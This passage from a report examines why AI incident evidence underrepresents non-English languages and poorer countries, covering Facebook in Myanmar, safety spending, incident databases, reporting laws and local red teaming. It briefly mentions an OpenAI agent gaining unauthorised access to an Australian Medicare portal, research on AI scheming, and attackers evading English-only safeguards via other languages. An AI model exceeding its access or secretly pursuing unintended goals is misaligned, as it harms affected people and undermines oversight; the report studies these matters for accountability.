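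Facebook received early warnings about hate speech in Myanmar. In November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local technology organisation, raised the problem with a senior Facebook official at a conference in Azerbaijan (Amnesty International, 2022). A year later, the Australian film-maker Aela Callan discussed it with a Facebook vice-president in California. In July 2014, a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The government briefly blocked Facebook. In 2015, the researcher Matt Schissler and the entrepreneur David Madden each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about how people were using the platform against Muslims.

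Reuters found that Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four by 2015, when Myanmar had 7.3 million active users. The form for reporting abusive posts was in English, and the company's software handled Burmese script poorly. Even in 2018, Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill every Muslim in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killings, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and about 700,000 of them fled. By June 2018, Facebook had about 60 people reviewing content from its 18 million users in Myanmar, or about one for every 300,000. In August 2018, the company acknowledged that it had been "too slow" to prevent misinformation and hate speech, according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*.

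People wrote the posts, and many of the worst came from military officers and nationalist monks. AI mainly chose which posts to show. In 2014, Facebook supported a local campaign that gave users stickers with a peaceful message to put on hateful posts. The ranking software treated the stickers as a sign of interest and showed those posts to more people. In 2020, the company found that its recommendations had produced over 70% of the views of a video by a leading anti-Rohingya monk, whom it had supposedly banned two years earlier.

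These findings show that the algorithms spread hatred, but not how much of the violence would have happened without them. A member of the UN's fact-finding mission told Amnesty International that his team had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked, so it did not examine them. Much of the evidence came from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021.

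The case is now in the AIID as Incident 169, but the database did not open to the public until 2020. An earlier entry might have added public pressure, but it would have given Facebook little information that activists had not already given it in person. Facebook, now Meta, declined to tell Amnesty what it had done before 2017, citing ongoing litigation. The reasons for its slow response therefore remain partly unknown.

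### What is known about Facebook's safety spending

At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted countries into tiers for protection during elections, according to internal documents described in Platformer's *The tier list*. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier and got continuous monitoring. Five countries were in the next tier and 22 in the one below. Everywhere else, Facebook would act on election content only if its moderators passed it on.

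News reports give slightly different figures for the balance of resources:

- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that 84% of the company's efforts against misinformation went to the United States, according to a summary from 2020.
- NZ Herald put the American share of the 2020 budget for developing misinformation-detection algorithms at 87%.
- National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) said that 13% of staff hours spent on moderating misinformation went to areas outside the United States.

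All three reports draw on the same leaked material, so they do not independently confirm one another. They cover only misinformation and do not break down spending by language. But most of Facebook's users live outside the United States, so each of their figures implies a large gap in spending per user.

Ranking a country as a high priority did not guarantee protection in its languages. India was in the top tier, yet an internal study found that Facebook missed much harmful content there because it had no software to detect it in Hindi or Bengali. In Afghanistan, even the instructions for reporting hate speech were badly translated. These failures would also have left fewer harmful posts in the company's own records, so these cases are evidence of part of the feedback loop.

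Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed UN principles that require businesses to consider the scale and severity of harms. She said it had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages and could move resources when a crisis developed. Limited resources require some ranking, but Facebook's criteria were not public, so outsiders could not check whether the ranking matched the risk.

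### Did uneven reporting cause uneven attention?

Researchers have measured uneven attention well, but they have hardly tested whether uneven reporting causes it. Wealth could produce both, because a rich country has more journalists to report harms and more profitable customers to protect. It would then have more reports and more safety spending even if neither affected the other. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) found that economic conditions and infrastructure helped to predict how AI develops in a language, even after accounting for the language's existing AI resources. That study covers language technology in general, but similar forces probably affect safety work.

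Staffing also matters. Rappler reported that Sophie Zhang, a Facebook employee who investigated political manipulation, asked the company to do more and was told that "human resources are limited".

The best evidence that publicity influenced Facebook comes from the Guardian's *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (2021), which examined internal documents on more than 30 cases of political manipulation in 25 countries. Facebook acted quickly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, and slowly or not at all in Afghanistan, Iraq, Mongolia, Mexico and much of Latin America. Its staff had already found all of these cases, so missing records cannot explain the difference. The investigation concluded that the company prioritized abuses that attracted media attention or affected wealthy countries, but it does not separate the effect of media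 attention from that of wealth.

Research on disaster relief comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't affect how badly the victims need help, so they probably reduce relief by pushing the disaster off the news. Researchers could run a comparable test for AI by checking whether a language receives more safety research after a database starts to search its newspapers, compared with similar languages that the database has not yet searched.

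Recording an incident often changes little by itself. *Whose Risks Count?* found 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not previously disclosed, and the company disclosed it afterwards in only 9% of those cases. When companies did take practical steps, they were under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. For example, Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. People in countries with weaker regulators might benefit much less from having the same incident recorded.

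Disclosure can sometimes help. Earlier research cited in the study found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Those operators had a legal duty to disclose, which most AI companies do not have for incidents in the Global South. Better records therefore seem likely to help most where someone can use them to pressure a company, though no study has yet shown this for language gaps.

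### Whether to rank severe risks by past incidents

Even complete records might be a poor guide to the most severe risks of advanced AI, because the worst events may not have happened yet. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, but there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without such a disaster. A funder who relied on past counts would probably spend nothing on this risk. On this view, it is better to rank severe risks by what AI systems can do and how much damage that could cause.

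*Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes a related criticism of incident databases. It is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. News reports tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies, and databases can take weeks or months to add a report, which is slow for a rapidly changing technology. The paper still uses real incidents as evidence, but looks for them in other public sources.

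The argument for ranking by capability is convincing for disasters that have never occurred. But capability tests measure only what a system can do, and the danger also depends on who uses it and whether its safeguards work for them. Testing those safeguards only in English could underestimate even a catastrophic risk, because an attacker can choose another language. Evidence of past misuse is also useful. For example, the interviews with former Boko Haram members are relevant to anyone trying to stop terrorists from misusing AI.

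People elsewhere can also learn from a failure in one region, even if it doesn't show how common such failures are. Events in Myanmar had shown by 2018 what could happen when a platform spread hatred in a language its safety systems could barely process. In 2020, Facebook placed Myanmar and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk. Yet the leaked documents showed that it had no software to detect misinformation in either country, and none to detect hate speech in Ethiopia, where a civil war was under way.

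## Ways to collect evidence from more languages and countries

Some harms are missing from databases because nobody realises that software caused them, and others because no database editor reads the local newspaper that reported them. Searching more news is a natural place to start, since finding a published story takes much less work than uncovering a hidden harm.

### Searching news in more languages

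Until August 2022, every report in the AIID was in English. McGregor and Varela (2022) explain in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that the database then began accepting reports in 133 languages. Software tags each report with its original language and translates it into every language the website supports, which at first meant only English and Spanish.

Translating the database's website into Spanish helps Spanish speakers read about the harms it already holds, but adds no new ones. Accepting reports in Hausa can add harms, provided that somebody submits them. Since a small group of contributors supplies most submissions, a Hausa story may still go unnoticed unless the database also searches Hausa newspapers.

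McGregor and Varela thought machine translation was good enough for finding and sharing incidents, but not for presenting the site in all 133 languages. Their example is a book by South Korea's first culture minister. Its title literally means "that, that", and can also mean "on the tip of my tongue". But the Korean word for "that" is also slang for male genitals, and Google Lens translated the title as an obscene insult.

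In an incident database, a mistake like this could make an innocent person appear abusive. It could also turn a report of a threat into nonsense, which an editor would skip. The second error is harder to catch because it leaves no entry to correct.

The AIID recommends labeling machine translations, linking to the original, letting readers correct mistakes, testing each language pair before releasing translations, and recruiting people who can deal with problems. Most of these safeguards help with text already on the site. Testing beforehand is the most useful for reports that a search might otherwise miss.

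The main burden is the time people spend checking what the software finds. Suppose it scans 100,000 Hausa articles a year, of which 50 describe an AI incident. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will flag 40 real cases and about 500 false alarms. At five minutes per article, a Hausa-speaking editor could check them all in about 45 hours. If bad translation halved the number of real cases it found, the editor would do nearly as much work to find only 20.

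The AIID's work in Kosovo is the best evidence that a deliberate search can find many missing cases. But an editor directed that search, so it doesn't show how well fully automatic scanning would work. Any wider search can also make harm appear to rise when it hasn't, unless the database separately counts the cases from its old sources.

### Paid monitors, fact-checkers and hotlines

Local monitors can find harms before newspapers do, investigate whether AI was involved, and keep a record, so that fewer harms are lost at the earliest stages of evidence collection. Iradukunda wants funders to support the journalists, researchers and civil society groups best placed to notice harms in Africa, and wants African governments to invest in national monitoring.

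Election monitors can record suspected uses of AI in online abuse. For Morocco's parliamentary election in September 2026, 21 civil society observers spent two weeks following online posts about 42 women who headed electoral lists. They recorded 628 cases of digital violence, including defamation, hate speech and threats, and suspected the use of AI in 23 of them. AIthropology Lab's *Who counts, who answers?* (2026) takes these figures from Moroccan press coverage of the study.

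If all the observers worked every day, they spent about 13 days of work per suspected AI case. But they were looking for every kind of digital violence, so adding AI to their list probably took little extra work. AI was suspected in just under 4% of the recorded cases, a proportion that can't be calculated from a collection of AI stories alone.

The 23 cases are suspected, not confirmed, uses of AI. There was no equivalent monitoring of male candidates, and it is unclear how much private messaging the observers covered. Observers of public posts also cannot see some harms, such as automated loan refusals.

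Fact-checkers are a cheaper source because many already investigate manipulated images and videos. But deepfakes and scams dominate the African record, so paying only fact-checkers could add African entries without covering the types of harm that are missing.

Hotlines can reach people whose harms are private. The Moroccan study proposed a national system for quickly receiving complaints about digital content during election campaigns. A hotline needs staff who speak the callers' languages and know what to do in an emergency, so it has continuing costs. It will also miss people who have never heard of it or do not know that anything went wrong.

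No single channel is likely to reach everyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined incident reporting in nine American industries and found that different people often know about different incidents. Most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. Together, the systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions.

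AI incident reporting is unlikely to get near that figure soon. Pilots usually know when they have hit a bird, but a rejected loan applicant may not know that software was involved in the decision.

### What raised reports of drug side effects

Medicine has much more experience of this problem. In 1968, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme for countries to share reports of suspected side effects. Its database, VigiBase, holds more than 25 million reports, and over 150 countries contribute, according to *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa*. (Pharmacovigilance means monitoring the safety of medicines.)

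*An analysis of the trends, characteristics, scope, and performance*, a study of Zimbabwe's reporting scheme, put Africa's share of these reports at 0.88%. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) put it at about 1% by October 2023. That is slightly lower than Africa's 1.3% share of the OECD's AI monitor, though the comparison is approximate because WHO's African region excludes some countries on the continent, such as Morocco. Low exposure is a less convincing explanation for medicines than for AI, because people use medicines in every country.

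Both VigiBase percentages count all reports since the programme began, so recent progress has little effect on them. In 2017, the number of reports from African countries rose by 25%, from Latin America by 61% and from Asia by 5%. Reports from poorer countries surged in 2021 and 2022 after the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines.

Training and prompting can raise reporting quickly. In Tanzania, reports of medicine side effects rose from 2 per million people in 2018 to 85 in 2019, after a programme that prompted people to report. That is still less than half of the 200 that WHO's monitoring centre asks for, according to *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*. A comparison of two years cannot rule out other causes, but side effects are very unlikely to have become more than 40 times as common. In Turkey, reports rose more slowly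 after a national awareness effort, from 1.5 per million people in 2005 to 32.1 in 2013.

Large differences within Africa suggest that national systems matter. In 2015, Namibia had 119 reports per million people and Kenya had 39, while Tanzania had fewer than two. Progress can also be hard to see in a global total. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* found that 7 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region met an indicator of vaccine-safety reporting in 2010, and 27 did so in 2019, a higher proportion than in WHO's European region. But richer countries tended to send reports to VigiBase, the global database, more often, so some cases recorded in poorer countries may never reach it.

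Collecting more reports does not necessarily bring in evidence from more countries. Three countries supplied 99% of Africa's reports of medication errors between 1997 and 2018. Funders can also narrow the evidence. *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*, a study in Uganda, warns that international support often goes to reporting for one disease, such as malaria or HIV, and leaves national reporting systems weak.

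Moldova had a similar experience. Reports rose from 72 in 2011 to 180 in 2012, and 55% of the 2012 reports concerned medicines for tuberculosis or HIV. *An in-depth analysis of pharmaceutical regulation in the Republic of Moldova* links this concentration to training by WHO and the Global Fund, which finances work on those diseases. A funder that pays monitors to look only for election deepfakes should expect a similar bias in reports of AI harms.

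Countries also need people to analyse the reports they collect. In a survey by Menang and colleagues, 26 of 50 respondents thought their country could adequately analyse its own drug-safety data. One regulator recalled people asking "where are the fruits" of collecting the data. People have less reason to report again if they never see a result.

The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors and nurses are trained to connect symptoms with medicines, and no profession has an equivalent role for AI. Social workers might notice wrongful benefit refusals and teachers might notice false accusations of cheating, but both would need training and somewhere to send their reports.

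### Legal duties to report

Some incidents are visible only to the company whose system caused them. Australia's government learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI said it had discovered the breach only in August 2026. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could currently choose whether to give such notifications. A government with fewer security staff would depend even more on companies choosing to notify it.

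Legal duties can replace this discretion, but they vary widely in which systems they cover:

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | 15 days, with less time for deaths and major disruption |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
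| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| Vietnam's Decree 142 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 72 hours for urgent incidents, five working days for other serious ones |

Under the EU law, a serious incident can include a breach of fundamental rights as well as death or physical damage. Harm from a European equivalent of South Africa's grant-vetting system could therefore count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems as a way to detect harmful patterns early and hold providers accountable. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models.

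The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But providers report incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred. If the same system harmed someone in Kenya, the provider would not have to report it under this rule.

The European Commission originally expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few reports are likely before those requirements take effect.

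The Californian and New York laws cover a much narrower set of dangers. They apply to frontier models, which developers train using more than 10^26 computing operations. In New York, reportable incidents include loss of control of such a model that causes death or injury. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Neither a wrongful grant refusal in South Africa nor the fake videos of Ghana's president would qualify.

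The public will see little of what companies report, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California must publish an anonymized summary each year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. The summary does not have to break the reports down by country or language. Members of the public can also submit reports in California, but the state is required to review only those from developers.

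Several governments have acted since May 2026. Illinois enacted new reporting requirements for large AI developers in July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois, California and New York are the three states that have enacted incident reporting for frontier AI. There is still no general federal duty to report incidents. A company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may not have to tell anyone (Merken and Scarcella, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026).

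Vietnam's Decree 142 took effect on 1 May. It covers deaths, disruption to public services and serious violations of people's rights. Businesses that use AI also have reporting duties, so the decree could apply to a bank that uses another company's chatbot. But Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that the government had not launched its AI portal by 5 June.

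Surveys of reporting laws can also have geographical gaps. Mengesha and colleagues listed only the EU, California and New York as having AI-specific reporting mandates in May 2026. They should probably have included Vietnam, whose AI law took effect in March. Wei and Heim also count China, which since 2023 has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government.

Australia plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described mandatory reporting as one of the recommendations his government had accepted. The recommendation is only that the government "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). In Brazil, an AI bill had passed the Senate and was before the lower house in October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação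 da IA é analisada* (2026).

Even a broad law cannot make a company report incidents it has not noticed. If a chatbot provider cannot recognise conversations about suicide in Hausa, it will have no Hausa incidents to report. Penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes, so Wei and Heim suggest that regulators may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible.

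### Audits as a condition of funding

Development banks and aid agencies could require independent audits of the AI systems they pay for. This would give auditors access they otherwise struggle to get. The audits could also reveal patterns that no individual victim can see, as the audit of Brazil's Robot Laura did.

A useful funding contract would guarantee access to data, set aside money for the audit and require publication in the language of the people affected. It would also need to specify what happens when an audit finds a serious fault. Otherwise the funder could receive a critical report and leave the system running.

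This remedy covers only systems that depend on outside funding, though governments can make similar demands when they buy AI with their own money. It could reproduce the bias in drug reporting if funders audit only the sectors they favour. Audits of error rates would still need follow-up interviews or records to show how many people were harmed.

### Local red teams and native-authored tests

Local red teams address a different gap, the types of harm missing from test datasets. The training experiments by Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the examples these teams write can also make models safer.

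The number of failures found in a red-teaming exercise depends on how much testing people do. If 30 participants test a model in Thai and 10 test it in Khmer, they will probably find more failures in Thai even if the model is equally safe in both. Organisers should therefore record the number of attempts and the time spent, as well as the number of successful attacks. They should also let participants choose some of the harms to test for, unlike the organisers of Singapore's regional challenge, who set the subject in advance.

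Tests written by native speakers can turn local knowledge into checks that developers can repeat. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, people describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water". An AI system that takes the phrase literally could miss a medical emergency, and a test translated from English might never include the phrase.

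Native authorship is not enough to make a test reliable. The Onuoha audit showed how much the quality of a dataset can vary by language, so developers should publish the following for each one:

- who wrote or translated the items, who checked them, and which dialect and script they used
- how many items remain after quality checks, by type of harm
- how many people labelled the items and how far they agreed
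- how often the judge model missed unsafe answers or wrongly flagged safe ones
- how many answers were unsafe, how many were refusals, and how many showed that the model had misunderstood

Checking the judge model is probably the most laborious of these. Estimating its sensitivity to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 unsafe answers, which means grading about 1,000 answers if one in ten is unsafe. If two graders each spend two minutes on every answer, that takes about 67 hours of work per language. A large AI company could easily do this for dozens of languages, but a volunteer project might struggle to do it for two.

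No project will soon cover every language. Chenai Chair, of the African language-technology group Masakhane, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on only 50. Test builders will have to choose which languages to cover, and the number of speakers is only one consideration. A language with fewer speakers may deserve priority if a government is about to use AI to give health advice in it.

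Developers can also train their models on a public test's questions, which raises scores without necessarily making the models safer in conversation. Keeping some questions private reduces this problem, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test.

### Shared standards and the Global South Network

A United Nations advisory group called in 2023 for a global system for reporting AI incidents. By July 2025, international institutions had proposed such systems but had not put any into effect, according to Wei and Heim. The OECD has a common reporting framework, and the European Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's.

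A UN-led standard could make records from different countries easier to compare. It should record where the harm occurred separately from where the developer is based, since databases that combine the two can make a harm in Nigeria look as if it happened in the United States. It should also record the language of the interaction, the language of the report and how the case was found. Analysts could then check whether a rise in Hausa cases came from a new search. Adding an entry type for gradual or statistical harms would preserve evidence that doesn't fit the current definition of an incident.

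But VigiBase shows that a shared system can achieve little by itself. A UN reporting form would also need money to collect and analyze reports locally.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI hopes to build some of that local capacity. It launched at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps.

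At the launch, the network announced five projects for the coming year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI
- a classification of gender-related harms, intended to support better incident reporting
- guidelines for public procurement
- evaluation methods, including work on effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI in health information systems

These were still plans, and the network set itself a deadline of early 2027 to start them. The benchmarks could reveal failures that English tests miss, and the gender project could help databases record harms that they now describe inconsistently. Neither would automatically produce a regular supply of incident reports.

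Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission linked the network to commitments that AI companies made at the same summit. The companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual performance benchmarks. Usage data by language and country would be particularly valuable, because most comparisons of harm lack figures on exposure. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

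### Risks for the people who report

People who report AI harms may be accusing their employer, a powerful company or their government. AIthropology Lab describes restrictions on civil society groups in Tunisia and prosecutions of online content creators in Egypt. Funders who ask people in such places to collect evidence should also pay for legal advice and secure communication. In medicine, *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa* suggests legal protection for people who report errors.

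Reporting systems can also protect people by limiting who knows their names. With confidential reporting, the organisation knows who sent the report but keeps the name private, so it can still ask the sender questions. Anonymous reporting is safer if the organisation suffers a leak or receives a court order, but staff may be unable to check the story. Removing a name is not always enough, because in a small language community a dialect and the date of a refused loan could identify the applicant.

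Consent matters even when a story is already public. Someone who spoke to a local newspaper may not have expected an English translation to remain in a global database for years. Hotlines should ask separately for permission to keep a case, share it with researchers and publish it. They should also let people report a harm without handing over their full chat history, which may contain details about other people.

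Much of the work now depends on volunteers, who submit incidents, correct translations and read abusive messages to help measure how harmful they are. Expecting speakers of languages with little research funding to do this for free would make the evidence gap harder to close. Projects should budget for normal wages and psychological support, and limit workers' exposure to disturbing material.

Monitors should be paid by the hour, because paying for each report would reward them for splitting one event into several or submitting weak cases. They should also be able to record that they searched and found nothing, since that is valuable evidence too.

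Some reports will be false. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, and a competitor can invent a complaint against a company. Databases should label each report as unverified, supported or disproved, and leave disproved reports out of their counts. Requiring proof before accepting any report would exclude too many real harms, especially where nobody can afford a forensic test.

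### Which losses each method can repair

| Method | Main loss it repairs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching more news with machine translation | Published cases that databases have not found | Harms that nobody published |
| Paid monitors and fact-checkers | Visible harms that nobody has recorded or connected with AI | Private decisions and messages |
| Hotlines | Private harms with no public record | People who do not know about the hotline or the harm |
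| Training professionals to report | Harms that people see at work but do not write down | Harms outside those workplaces |
| Legal duties to report | Incidents visible only to companies | Harms outside the law's scope, and public evidence where reports stay secret |
| Audits required by funders | Patterns that individual victims cannot see | Systems without such funding, and often the number of people harmed |
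| Local red teaming | Types of harm missing from datasets | How often those harms occur |
| Native-authored tests with results for each language | Failures hidden by translation, weak judge models or averages | Harms that the test writers did not anticipate |
| Shared reporting standards | Cases lost or distorted because definitions and records differ | Harms that nobody reports |
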